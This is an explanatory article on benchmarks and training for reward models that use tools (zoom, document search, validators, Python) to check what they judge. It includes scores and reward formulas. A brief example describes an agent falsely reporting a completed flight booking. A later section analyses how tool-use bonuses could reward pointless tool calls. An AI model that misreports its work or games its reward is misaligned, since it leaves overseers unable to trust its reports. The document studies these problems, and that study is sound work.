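# Benchmarks for reward models that must use tools to check what they judge

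## Reward models, judges and the evidence they can see

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of another AI system. Developers use reward models to train language models, to choose among several answers to one question, and to evaluate finished systems. Most reward models only read a question and one or more answers, then return a score or a preference. Some newer ones can first use tools to enlarge part of an image, fetch a page from a long document or run code, and then take the result into account. Since late 2025, researchers have been building benchmarks to test whether using tools improves their judgments.

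"Judge" is a broader term than "reward model" and covers any model that gives a verdict on an output. The output being judged is called the candidate, and it can be a one-line answer, a long report or the full record of an agent's work.

### What reward models are for

Some outputs can be checked without a judge. For example, a unit test shows whether a function works, and an answer key shows whether an arithmetic answer is right. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checks need a known answer or an exact specification, and many tasks have neither. For those tasks, a reward model can stand in for the check. It is a function that takes a problem, a response and sometimes extra context, such as a reference answer, and returns a number.

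That number has several uses. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, uses a reward model to judge open-ended quality, where no exact check exists. It takes its prompts from a public dataset of human preferences but doesn't use that dataset's human labels in the reinforcement learning. An open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores everything the policy writes, and the recipe adds a penalty for length. If the reward model consistently misjudges some kind of answer, no human label corrects the error during training.

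A reward model can also help after training. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A majority vote among the N answers takes less compute, but it tends to fail on questions that the system gets wrong more often than right. A good reward model can still pick the one correct answer when the others are wrong. Developers also use reward models to filter synthetic training data, which is much the same operation on a larger scale.

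The last use is evaluation, where the verdict goes into a report or leaderboard and doesn't directly change any model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls any logic that scores an agent's performance a "grader", and lists models as graders alongside code and people. Model graders can score open-ended work that code cannot, but they cost more than code, can give different verdicts on different runs, and need calibration against human graders.

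### Scores, written verdicts and comparisons

*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that can call image and document tools. Its first figure shows the model choosing the better of two answers to a question about a consumer complaint form at least 14 pages long. The question asks for the zip code of the address where people send the form. One answer gives 89104 and the other gives 89706. The correct code is 89706, and the evidence for it is on page 5.

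A scalar reward model would turn each answer into a number and write nothing else. Engineers usually build one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single value. They often train it on pairs with a known better answer. The standard loss for one pair, which Liu and colleagues trace to the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, is

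−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the score of the better answer, r⁻ is the score of the worse one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose 89706 scores two points above 89104. The loss is then about 0.13. If it scores two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a single score from such a model has no fixed meaning.

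A generative reward model writes its assessment in words, and a program extracts the score or preference from the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, run their model several times, have it rate each response from 1 to 10 on each run, and add up the ratings. Repetition is worthwhile because the model can write a different assessment on each run, whereas a scalar model usually returns the same number every time.

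"Generative reward model" usually means a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also applies the term to judges that output only "A" or "B". It calls these Answer-Only judges and calls the ones that reason first Thinking judges.

A judge can look at candidates together or one at a time, whatever form its output takes. In pairwise judging, it sees both zip-code answers and names the better one. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and rates it or says whether it is right. A pairwise judge has to name a winner even when both answers are wrong, so "Answer 2 is better" does not by itself mean that the zip code is 89706. In the prompt that Ding and colleagues use for comparisons, correctness comes first, but if neither answer is correct, the judge should choose whichever is better in other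 respects.

Each format has practical drawbacks. A purely pairwise judge can hardly rate a response on its own. Its verdict can also depend on which response it sees first. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of reward models for image generation, reports substantial inconsistency when the two candidates swap places, especially among the smaller models it evaluated. A policy trained on such verdicts could receive contradictory feedback about the same pair. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of candidates. Eight candidates need eight pointwise ratings, but comparing every pair takes 28 verdicts, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

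Comparing two responses can be easier than scoring each one separately. On the benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media, generative reward models did significantly better when they compared the responses directly than when they scored each one and the researchers compared the scores.

### How researchers test a judge

Researchers test a judge on cases with known verdicts. A typical item has a question, a set of candidates and a ground-truth label that the judge does not see. The candidates are stored in advance, so every judge sees the same ones. A program compares the judge's verdict with the label, and accuracy is the share of items on which the two agree.

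Liu, Wang and colleagues use a strict rule to decide whether a judge's scores agree with the label. When there are two or more responses, the judge is correct only if it scores the response labeled best higher than every other. A judge that gives both zip codes 7 out of 10 therefore gets the item wrong. When there is only one response, its score must equal the label.

Accuracy therefore means agreement with the labels, and labels differ in the evidence behind them. Anyone can check the zip-code label by opening page 5, but labels for creative writing can't be checked that way. Raychev and colleagues start from pairs of stories posted on Reddit and treat the story with more votes in each pair as the better one. They train a large judge on those pairs, and it agrees with the votes on 79% of the pairs held back for validation. They then use that judge to relabel other pairs, and they train and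 test smaller judges on the new labels, so the smaller judges' accuracy measures agreement with the large judge rather than with the Reddit votes.

The same study shows that a judge can match stored labels more often and still be less useful for training new policies. The Thinking judges matched the labels more often than the Answer-Only judges at every size, but policies trained on the Answer-Only judges' preferences reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. This does not establish that reasoning itself made the judges less useful, because the two kinds of judge also had different training methods and the large learned judge rated the results.

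### Judging with and without tools

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, give a compact definition of the ordinary case, in which the judge works from a fixed packet of material:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the candidate (or set of candidates), C is the context that comes with it, and ŷ is the verdict. C can include the question, a list of criteria, a reference answer or worked examples. A judge of this kind is static. It may be very capable and may reason at length before it answers, but it can work only from x, C and what the model learned in training. A Thinking judge in the sense of Raychev and colleagues is still static, because more reasoning can help it make better use of the pages it has but cannot retrieve missing ones.

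According to You and colleagues, the packet can fall short in two ways. Sometimes the deciding fact is a state of the world that the text does not record. In an example from Anthropic, an agent (an AI system that works through a task by calling tools over many steps) ends its trajectory by saying it has booked a flight. A trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the complete record of one attempt, including tool calls and their results. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge that has only the closing message cannot tell whether it does, because a false report of success can read exactly like a true one.

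In other cases, whether an answer is correct depends on a public fact that the judge doesn't have. One of the survey's examples is whether a stated dosage matches the current prescribing information. A static judge can rely only on what it learned in training, so it may mark down a correct answer if the guidance has since changed.

A tool-using judge can go and look. It does so by means of tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments, for instance a file name and a search query. The surrounding software runs the function and passes the result back to the model. You and colleagues describe the whole process with four expressions:

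- aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ): given its current state sₜ, the judge's policy π selects an action aₜ.
- oₜ = Ω(aₜ): the action returns an observation oₜ.
- sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ): an update u adds the action and the observation to the state.
- ŷ = g(sₙ): after n rounds the judge stops and derives the verdict from the final state.

The starting state s₀ holds the candidate and the initial context. If n is zero, the judge decides from s₀ alone, which is the static case. The two kinds of judge differ only in the observations. The definition allows π to be a fixed list of checks or to choose each step based on the last result. It also covers more than tools, since the survey counts an exchange of critiques between two judges as an action. Such an exchange may improve a verdict, but if both judges have the same packet, it adds no facts from outside that packet.

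The complaint form example shows the difference. Here x is the pair of answers, and C contains the question and the judge's view of the form. The static judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles text and images. It finds a section headed "Mail to" with an address on East Sahara Avenue in Las Vegas, zip code 89104. This matches the first answer, so it picks that answer. Its reasoning cites a specific place on the form and a full street address, so a reader without the document would probably believe it.

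ARM-Thinker first notes that the two answers differ in the zip code and that it has two document tools. It calls the one that searches pages by query, with the file name and a query about the address's zip code (a₀). The tool returns images of pages 7, 5, 10, 14 and 13, in that order (o₀). With those pages added to its state, the model finds a mailing address in Carson City, Nevada, on page 5, with the zip code 89706. After this one round, it chooses the second answer, which matches the label. The judge's own thoughts, calls and observations also form a trajectory, so a reader can trace the verdict back to a page.

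### What made the difference?

The retrieval may well have corrected the verdict, but the two models also differ in their training. ARM-Thinker started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model that chose 89104, and then went through fine-tuning on more than 40,000 examples and two stages of reinforcement learning. That training could have made it better at reading forms even without tools.

It is also uncertain what the tool added. The prompt that Ding and colleagues use for document tasks in ARMBench-VL, the benchmark they published with the model, mentions a combined image of the pages. The static judge may therefore have already had page 5, perhaps too small to read. If so, the retrieval supplied a legible copy of something already in C, and a larger image might have worked as well as a search tool. The result could also be luck, since a judge that guesses between two candidates is right half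 the time and the figure shows only one case.

Adding more cases does not solve this problem if they are the wrong kind. In their survey, You et al. compared five agentic judges, several of which use tools, with reasoning reward models that do not make such checks, on three widely used benchmarks of stored response pairs. The agentic judges were not uniformly better. Perhaps the extra checks help less than their designers hoped, or perhaps most of the pairs already contain everything a judge needs, so tools add nothing. You et al. note that benchmarks of this type do not isolate what tool use contributes, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

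## What benchmarks of fixed response pairs measure and miss

The three benchmarks of stored pairs that You and colleagues used provide no tools, but a judge can use its own. Whether a tool can raise the score depends on who wrote the two responses, how they differ, and whether a judge can see the difference just by reading.

### Where the pairs come from

*RewardBench* (2024), the oldest of the three, reuses material from earlier datasets. Its chat pairs come from AlpacaEval and MT Bench, two evaluation sets for open-ended conversation, and a harder chat category adds trick questions and responses to subtly different instructions. In many safety pairs, the better response is a refusal and the worse one is harmful text. The safety category also includes harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words, for which a judge should not favor a refusal. The reasoning category pairs working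 code with buggy code, and reference solutions to maths problems with a model's incorrect attempts.

Labels in the reasoning category mark which response is correct, but a judge can agree with them without working out whether a response is correct. The correct and incorrect maths solutions have different authors, so a judge could pick the correct reference solution by its style without checking any steps.

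*RM-Bench* (2024) makes that shortcut harder. It covers chat, code, maths and safety. The same strong model, GPT-4o, wrote both responses in most pairs, while an uncensored model supplied harmful ones. The benchmark also includes versions of each response in different styles, so a judge that prefers one style will choose the wrong response in some combinations. In *JudgeBench*, the last of the three, the labels record objective correctness.

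In RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, a typical item has one good response and three bad ones. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on five of its tasks. The closest equivalents for models that handle images are VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, where the prompt includes a picture.

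| Benchmark | Items | Format | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | better of two | chat, hard chat, safety, code and maths |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | better of two | chat, code, maths, safety |
| JudgeBench | 620 | better of two | knowledge, reasoning, maths, code |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | best of four, and ties | instruction following, maths, facts, focus, safety |
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | better of two | hallucination, reasoning, general questions |
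| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | better of two | correctness, preference, knowledge, maths, code, safety, questions about images |

The sizes come from You et al. and Ding et al., which differ on RM-Bench. The survey lists 1,237 items and the ARM-Thinker paper lists 1,327, probably because two digits were swapped in one of them.

### Three gaps between the input and the verdict

A static judge sometimes gets a pair wrong because it reasons badly about material it can see clearly. Tools help more when the deciding evidence is absent from the input, hard to make out, or available only through a calculation that is easy to get wrong by reading alone. The survey describes versions of the first case, and the other two come from the tracks of ARMBench-VL.

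Stored response pairs can lack the evidence needed to judge them, as with a flight booking that exists only in a database or a dosage that depends on current guidance. You et al. also mention recordings of an agent at a computer that do not fully capture what happened to the files. A judge with web search can look up a public fact as easily for a stored pair as for a new one. But if a benchmark stores only the two texts, no tool can recover the database, so a judge with tools is no better able to check the booking than one without. Such items need a recording of the final state or a restored environment, which is why benchmarks of agent trajectories take a different form.

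Two ARMBench-VL tracks test judges on evidence that is hard to make out. One item asks which marketing channel led to the most conversions, according to a chart in a long document. One response says paid search and the other says direct traffic. Page 16 shows that it was direct traffic, but the judge receives the pages as screenshots and has to find the right one and read it. Another item asks which animals appear in yellow on a dark red box in a photograph. One response says fish, the other says crabs, and both argue from what seafood packaging usually looks like. Comparing those arguments won't show which answer is right, so the judge has to look at the box, which may be possible only with a tool that enlarges that part of the image.

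The remaining track has items where the judge can see everything it needs but still has to calculate. One prompt asks for a story of 120 to 150 words set on a patio. The stored response breaks the word limit, as a judge can establish by counting the words.

Language models are bad at counting without tools, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. The prompt asks for a letter to a friend, in English and all in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. Qwen3-8B, an open text model, counts 23 in response A and 20 in response B, then writes that B contains more and picks B. TIR-Judge, which the researchers trained from the same kind of model to write and run Python, runs a program that counts 58 in A and 60 in B. The program also finds that B is not entirely in capitals, so TIR-Judge correctly picks A.

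You et al. list execution results among the things missing from a static judge's input. For a self-contained function, though, the result follows from the code and the test input, so a patient enough reader could work it out. But the result of a program that calls a live service depends on something outside the text.

Whether a judge needs a tool depends on its abilities. A model with sharper vision may read the box without enlarging it, and one that reasons more carefully may count the words correctly without a tool.

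### Tool-using judges on text pairs

The survey's score table lists five agentic judges and three reward models that reason only in text. Four of the agentic judges use tools. The fifth, Multi-Agent Verification, instead has several models each check one aspect and adds up their approvals.

| Judge | How it checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-8B | runs Python | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
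| Agentic Reward Model | adds correctness checks to a preference score | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | one model per aspect | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | picks a tool by type of reasoning | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis-7B | calls external tools | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM-7B | text only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM-7B | text only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1-Distill-7B | text only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

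On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge-8B scores almost ten points higher than Think-RM-7B, the best text-only model, but the other four agentic judges score lower than all three text-only models. On JudgeBench, even TIR-Judge scores one point lower than RM-R1.

That last result looks like a copying error. The survey's category scores for TIR-Judge on JudgeBench are identical to those Xu and colleagues report for a 4-billion-parameter version that rates each response separately. The survey's other two TIR-Judge entries come from an 8-billion-parameter version that compares responses directly, and it scored 72.0 on JudgeBench. With that correction, TIR-Judge leads on all three benchmarks. Agentic judges still have no uniform advantage, since the other four do worse than the text-only models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

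The table does not isolate the effect of tools, because the judges also differ in base model and training. Qwen3-8B, the base model of TIR-Judge, scores 77.9 on RM-Bench when it compares responses without tools or any training as a judge. That is four points above Think-RM-7B, so a good part of TIR-Judge's lead was present before any tool use. The base model matters for the weaker entries too. When Xu and colleagues ran Agentic Reward Model with Qwen3 as its language model, it scored 69.7 on RM-Bench and 59.4 on JudgeBench, about five and seven points higher than in the survey.

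You et al. copied the scores for TIR-Judge and the text-only models from published tables and used released code to reproduce missing entries for the other methods. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, every copied score is higher than every score not marked as copied. The lower-scoring methods may be worse, but differences in prompts and settings could produce the same pattern. Two of the JudgeBench scores are below the 50 expected from guessing.

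### The same pattern with images

ARM-Thinker scores 67.8 on VL-RewardBench. Two reward models published in 2026 do better without any tools, and both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as ARM-Thinker does.

One is Proxy-GRM, which Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) present in *Rationale Matters*. It writes a list of criteria, assesses both responses against them and then gives a verdict. During training it receives extra reward if a second model can reach the right verdict using those criteria. It scores 75.2. A version trained only on 10,000 worked examples, before any reinforcement learning, scores 69.5, already higher than ARM-Thinker.

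The other is VL-MDR, from *Learning What Matters* by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), which generates no text. It predicts from the prompt which three of 21 qualities matter most, such as object location or common-sense reasoning, then scores the response on each and combines the scores into one number. The researchers report 73.1 over all items and 71.8 when the benchmark's three categories count equally. ARM-Thinker's 67.8 is an average over all items, so it should be compared with 73.1.

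A gap of five to seven points on this benchmark may not mean much, because the research groups measure differently. Ding and colleagues report a score of 50.1 for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Chen and colleagues report 31.9 for the same model, about 18 points lower. Ranking the groups' trained models with confidence would require testing them with the same prompts and scoring rules.

Across the categories, VL-MDR's lead over ARM-Thinker is smallest on hallucination (75.2 against 72.0), where the judge has to notice that a response describes something the image does not show, and largest on general questions (71.3 against 55.7). A zoom tool should help most with hallucination and least with general questions, so the pattern fits the idea that ARM-Thinker's weakness lies in its general preferences rather than its tools. This is only a hint, because Ding and colleagues compared ARM-Thinker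 with and without tools on ARMBench-VL and some visual question-answering tests, but not on VL-RewardBench.

### Why the totals barely move

Perhaps too few items lack something that a tool could provide, or perhaps tools add little when the input is already sufficient. Both explanations can be true. Researchers can test them by giving one judge the same pairs with and without tools and examining the results separately for each type of pair.

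Xu and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, neither of which they had trained as a judge. The tool was a Python interpreter. Besides the three benchmarks above, they used pairs from PPE Correctness, a collection with responses to maths problems, coding tasks and instructions that a program can check.

| Pairs | Qwen3-8B, no tool | Qwen3-8B, Python | Gemini-2.5-Flash, no tool | Gemini-2.5-Flash, Python |
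|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.0 | 86.2 | 93.4 | 90.1 |
| RM-Bench | 77.9 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 65.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| PPE, competition maths | 80.2 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| PPE, checkable instructions | 58.4 | 60.8 | 75.0 | 84.0 |
| PPE, short programs | 57.8 | 54.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 |

With Python, both models did slightly worse on the three mixed benchmarks but better on maths and checkable instructions, and Gemini gained nine points on the instructions. Fixed pairs can therefore show the benefit of a tool, but the totals of the mixed benchmarks combine pairs where a tool helps with pairs where it doesn't. RewardBench and RM-Bench include chat and safety, where there is usually nothing to run. JudgeBench includes neither, but its total also combines gains and losses. With Python, both models gained more than three points on its maths pairs and did worse on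 knowledge and reasoning.

A judge that doesn't improve with tools may be using them badly, so the lack of improvement doesn't prove that the items need no tools. Xu and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' small gains to weak code-writing, and some of Gemini's losses to a limit on tool calls, because it sometimes made too many and never reached a verdict. When Qwen3-8B rated responses to the checkable instructions one at a time, access to Python cut its accuracy from 57.4 to 34.0, even though those items plainly call for counting.

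Training removes much of this problem but makes it harder to tell how much of a gain comes from tool use. TIR-Judge scores 5.8 points higher than its base model on RM-Bench overall and 5.3 points higher on safety. Its training discouraged tool calls on safety prompts, so the safety gain probably came from learning to judge rather than from Python. The fairest comparison is a separate experiment in which Xu and colleagues trained judges on identical data with and without code execution. The judges with Python were more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judges were slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety pairs.

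*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that an item's difficulty matters as well as its subject. In the paper's system, a model first decides whether a web search, code check or maths check would be useful. If so, the system runs the check and passes the results to a model that makes the final choice. Otherwise, an ordinary static judge decides.

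Static judges of the GPT-4 generation were already right on more than 97% of RewardBench's simple code pairs, and adding tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. The researchers suspect the extra steps added noise. They then built 310 harder pairs from competitive programming problems, each with a correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. A static judge with a detailed prompt chose the correct solution in only 38% of these pairs, and tools raised that to 72%. So both explanations hold for code. Reading is enough for the easy pairs, and an average dominated by such pairs would hide the large benefit of tools on the hard ones.

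The 34-point gain overstates what running the code contributed. All the static judges scored between 26% and 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they favored something about GPT-4's failed solutions. Findeis and colleagues mention that models tend to favor text like their own. Part of the gain therefore came from removing a bias that the choice of pairs had introduced. Having one model write both responses, as RM-Bench does, would have reduced that bias.

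Their results on factual claims call for similar caution. They asked a model for two long factual answers and inserted errors into one by hand. With a bare instruction to pick the better text, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time, and the system with web search was right 81% of the time. But with a more detailed prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without search, and adding search gained only two points. Much of the evidence that search seemed to supply was something the model already knew but had not used.

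The tools in these text experiments were Python and web search, so the results concern calculation and public facts. They don't cover page 16, the dark red box, or the state of a database. A tool-using judge with no advantage on RM-Bench may still have a large advantage when it has to find a page or inspect a file.

### Where running code pays off

Running code helps a judge most when an instruction sets a condition that a program can test, such as a word limit or a required number of letters. On PPE's pairs of this kind, the two 8-billion-parameter versions of TIR-Judge score 80.8 and 85.7, while RRM-32B and RM-R1-32B, text-only judges with four times as many parameters, score 60.2 and 63.3. On RewardBench 2, one version of TIR-Judge-8B also does better on instruction following, scoring 58.1 against 41.9 for Claude Opus 4 without the tool. But on factual questions, where Python is of little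 use, it scores 63.8 and Claude Opus 4 scores 82.7.

Running code helps judges less reliably on pairs of coding responses, because the judge has to write a test that exposes the bug, and a poor test can make a broken program look correct. On CodeJudgeBench, a set of such pairs, TIR-Judge-8B scores 69.3 to 70.0, compared with 60.8 for its untrained base model. RRM-32B scores 76.3 without running any code. These judges all date from 2025. Newer models may gain more from running code because they write better tests, or may need it less because they read code better.

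In maths, a program can check the arithmetic but may not reveal that a solution set up the problem wrongly. Findeis and colleagues collected 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve and paired its wrong answers with correct ones. Their system chose correctly only about 56% of the time, and a static judge with a detailed prompt did better. On RewardMATH, another set of maths solutions, their system did better than the static judge. Strong text-only judges can also assess many solutions correctly without a calculator. On PPE's competition maths, RRM-32B scores 94.3 and RM-R1-32B 95.4, while the best TIR-Judge scores 94.0.

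## How a reward model uses tools to reach a verdict

ARM-Thinker has tools for images and long documents as well as text, and it chooses them one call at a time. The ARM-Thinker paper describes the software in enough detail to trace a verdict from start to finish and see where it can go wrong.

### One verdict, step by step

The judge starts with a question, an image or document, the candidates and a list of available tools. It then repeats a cycle that Ding and colleagues take from ReAct, an earlier method for language-model agents:

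1. **Thought.** The model writes down what it has worked out and what it still needs to check.
2. **Action.** It either calls one tool or gives its verdict, which ends the process.
3. **Observation.** The model receives the resulting text or image.

The prompt allows several turns, with one tool call per turn. If a call fails, the model can try again or decide without it. It can also give a verdict right after its first thought.

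A model cannot type an image into a tool call, and it may make mistakes when copying a long response. The software therefore keeps an indexed memory with one list for texts and one for images. Each item has a name, such as resp_1 for a candidate response or img_0 for an image. The judge gives only the name in a tool call, and the software finds the item. New crops go into the same memory, so the judge can return to them later. If the judge uses a name that doesn't exist, the tool returns a list of the valid names. You et al. call this artifact memory because it keeps the items from one case available for reopening, and it does not carry lessons from one case to the next.

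### What each tool returns

The zoom tool takes an image name and a rectangle. Ding and colleagues explain in their supplement that the coordinates run from 0 to 1000 on each axis whatever the image's size, so a rectangle from 500 to 600 on the horizontal axis covers a tenth of the width. The software rejects impossible rectangles and expands any that would produce a crop less than 28 pixels wide or high. It may also double the size of a very small crop. The tool returns the crop and a short prompt to continue reasoning.

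These checks catch malformed requests but not crops of the wrong place. A judge that needs to see the dark red box can crop the shelf beside it and still get a valid image back. Enlargement is also limited, since doubling the size of a tiny crop adds no detail that the photograph lacked.

One of the two document tools takes a document name and a query in ordinary language. It uses CLIP-ViT-B/32, a small model trained to match pictures with captions, to turn the query into a list of 512 numbers, then searches a database for the pages of that document with the most similar lists. It returns up to five pages side by side in one image, along with their page numbers and a suggestion to reword the query if the pages look irrelevant.

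This search can miss the right page, because a model trained on captions may be bad at telling which of several dense pages contains a particular number. In the complaint-form example, the page with the zip code ranked second of the five pages returned. If it had ranked sixth, the judge would have seen only wrong pages. The right page can also come back too small to read. The software limits each page's longer side to 1,120 pixels, or about 100 pixels per inch for a letter-size page. If the combined image is still too large, the software shrinks it again.

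The other document tool takes a page number and returns that page. It doesn't require a search, but the judge must already have a page number to request. According to Ding and colleagues, the model often searches first and then opens individual pages. The 1,120-pixel limit still applies, so a page opened by number is more legible only if the software had to shrink the combined image a second time.

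The third family consists of 19 text validators, which are small programs that each check one kind of constraint:

- Six check length, such as the number of words, sentences or paragraphs.
- Nine check wording, such as forbidden phrases or a required opening.
- Two count keywords.
- Two check the number of decimal places.

For the patio story, the judge would choose the word-count validator, name the stored response, and enter limits of 120 and 150 words. The tool returns only true or false.

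A validator's answer is reliable if the judge has set up the check correctly. If the judge enters the wrong limits, the validator checks the wrong requirement and doesn't return a word count that could reveal the mistake. Validators separate paragraphs by blank lines, so a response with single line breaks may count as one paragraph. They ignore capitalization when matching text, and none of them could check the all-capitals letter that TIR-Judge tested with Python. No validator covers tone or relevance, so the judge has to assess them by reading.

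### Training with examples and rewards

ARM-Thinker starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rarely calls tools without training. Its first training stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good examples. Many source datasets had only a question, an image and a correct answer, so Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write flawed alternatives. They removed questions the starting model judged correctly in all five attempts. Stronger models then worked through the remaining cases in the same loop, and the researchers kept trajectories with a valid format, a correct verdict and successful tool calls.

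The resulting set has about 40,000 general comparisons, 4,000 zoom examples, 1,000 document examples and 1,000 instruction-following examples. The last three are tool tasks and make up about 13% of the set.

Two stages of reinforcement learning follow, both using an algorithm called GRPO. The model attempts each case several times, and GRPO makes attempts with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The cases include about 20,000 for zooming and 4,000 for document search. The researchers left out instruction following because they considered those tasks plentiful but not difficult, and they report that the model learned to handle them anyway.

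The reward in the first of these stages is

R = F + T · [at least one tool call]

where F is credit for following the output format and T is a bonus for trying a tool. The bracket equals 1 if the judge called a tool and 0 if it didn't. Whether the verdict is right does not matter yet. A judge that makes a pointless crop and picks the wrong response still gets the full reward, because the aim is to make it explore its tools.

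The second stage adds A, credit for a correct verdict, and S, extra credit for a successful tool call:

| Verdict | Tool calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | at least one | F + T |
| right | none succeeded | F + A |
| right | at least one succeeded | F + A + S |

The formula does not cover a wrong verdict without a tool call, which presumably earns only F.

Ding and colleagues describe S as credit for tool use that directly contributes to a correct verdict, but the formula requires only a correct verdict and a successful call in the same trajectory. Suppose the judge attempts the question about the yellow animals eight times and correctly chooses "fish" every time. In four attempts it crops the wrong shelf, and in the other four it uses no tool. If the software counts any valid crop as a success, the four attempts with useless crops score above average, and training makes such crops more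 common. This could happen often in pairwise judging, where a guess is right half the time.

### Do the bonuses teach useful checks?

To test their reward design, Ding and colleagues trained the model with two simpler rewards as well:

| Reward | Accuracy | Tool calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy and format only | 77.5% | about 0.7 |
| constant bonus for using a tool | 78.5% | about 1.15 |
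| ARM-Thinker's reward | highest of the three | about 1.12 |

The paper concludes that the accuracy-only reward leads to too few calls and the constant bonus to too many, while its proposed reward teaches the model to call tools when they are useful. The low call rate and lower accuracy under the accuracy-only reward suggest that some encouragement to call tools helps. The evidence against the constant bonus is weaker, because the difference between 1.15 and 1.12 calls per case is only three calls per hundred cases, and the figure shows a single training curve for each reward. The number of calls also doesn't show whether the judge checked the right things.

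Research on models that answer questions about images gives reason to check. *DeepEyes* (2025) presents a model that learned through reinforcement learning to inspect parts of an image. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for its reward, which includes a bonus whenever the answer is correct and the model used a tool. ARM-Thinker's S works in much the same way.

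*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined the crops made by DeepEyes and a similar model, Pixel-Reasoner, on V\*, a benchmark that requires finding a small object in a large image. GPT-4o judged that at least one crop contained the object in 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. These figures don't measure ARM-Thinker's behavior, but they show that a model can be accurate and call tools regularly without looking at the right evidence.

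*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem partly to bonuses that treat useful and useless calls alike. It multiplies the bonus by the share of calls that succeeded and helped, with the model itself judging whether each image helped. Hou and colleagues use a separate judge to rate each tool result. Both methods reward relevance more directly, but they rely on another judgment that could be wrong. *TACO* (2026) avoids this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the tool. It rewards the call for any improvement and gives no reward if nothing changes.

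Other designs make unsuccessful tool use costly. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trains a model to work in two modes, with or without a zoom tool. In the tool mode, a call followed by a wrong answer brings a penalty. TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues trained to run Python, has a stricter rule:

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 · [format and tool use both acceptable])

C is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong verdict scores 0 however well the judge used its tool. A correct verdict gets the full point only if the format is valid, the code runs without errors and the judge calls the tool at most three times. Otherwise it gets 0.1. On chat and safety prompts, the judge gets the full point only if it doesn't call the tool.

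| Reward | Effect of a tool call when the result is right | Effect of a tool call when the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ARM-Thinker, final stage | bonus S if the call succeeds | bonus T |
| DeepEyes | bonus of 1 | no bonus |
| *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, tool mode | bonus of 1, before weighting | penalty of 0.5, before weighting |
| TIR-Judge | no bonus, and a loss of 0.9 if the call breaks the rules | none, as the reward is already 0 |

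TIR-Judge therefore benefits from running code only if the result makes a correct verdict more likely. But a model that starts out bad at using tools may stop calling them.

### Did ARM-Thinker learn tool use from rewards alone?

Ding and colleagues say that ARM-Thinker's tool use emerged from rewards, without demonstrations in its training data. That conflicts with their account of the supervised stage, which included thousands of examples in which stronger models called tools. They say those examples were meant to teach correct tool use, because models of this kind are usually poor at calling unfamiliar tools.

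*ARM-Thinker* contrasts its model with DeepEyes, which it describes as trained on tool-use demonstrations. But *DeepEyes* reports that its model learned through reinforcement learning, without a prior supervised stage on collected reasoning examples.

A narrower version of the claim is plausible. ARM-Thinker may have learned how to call tools from the examples and when to call them from the rewards. Testing the model with the same tools before and after reinforcement learning would show how much each stage contributed.

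Training on examples before reinforcement learning can be important. When Hou and colleagues skipped this step with models such as Qwen2.5-VL, attempts that used code were correct less often than direct answers, and the models soon stopped using code.

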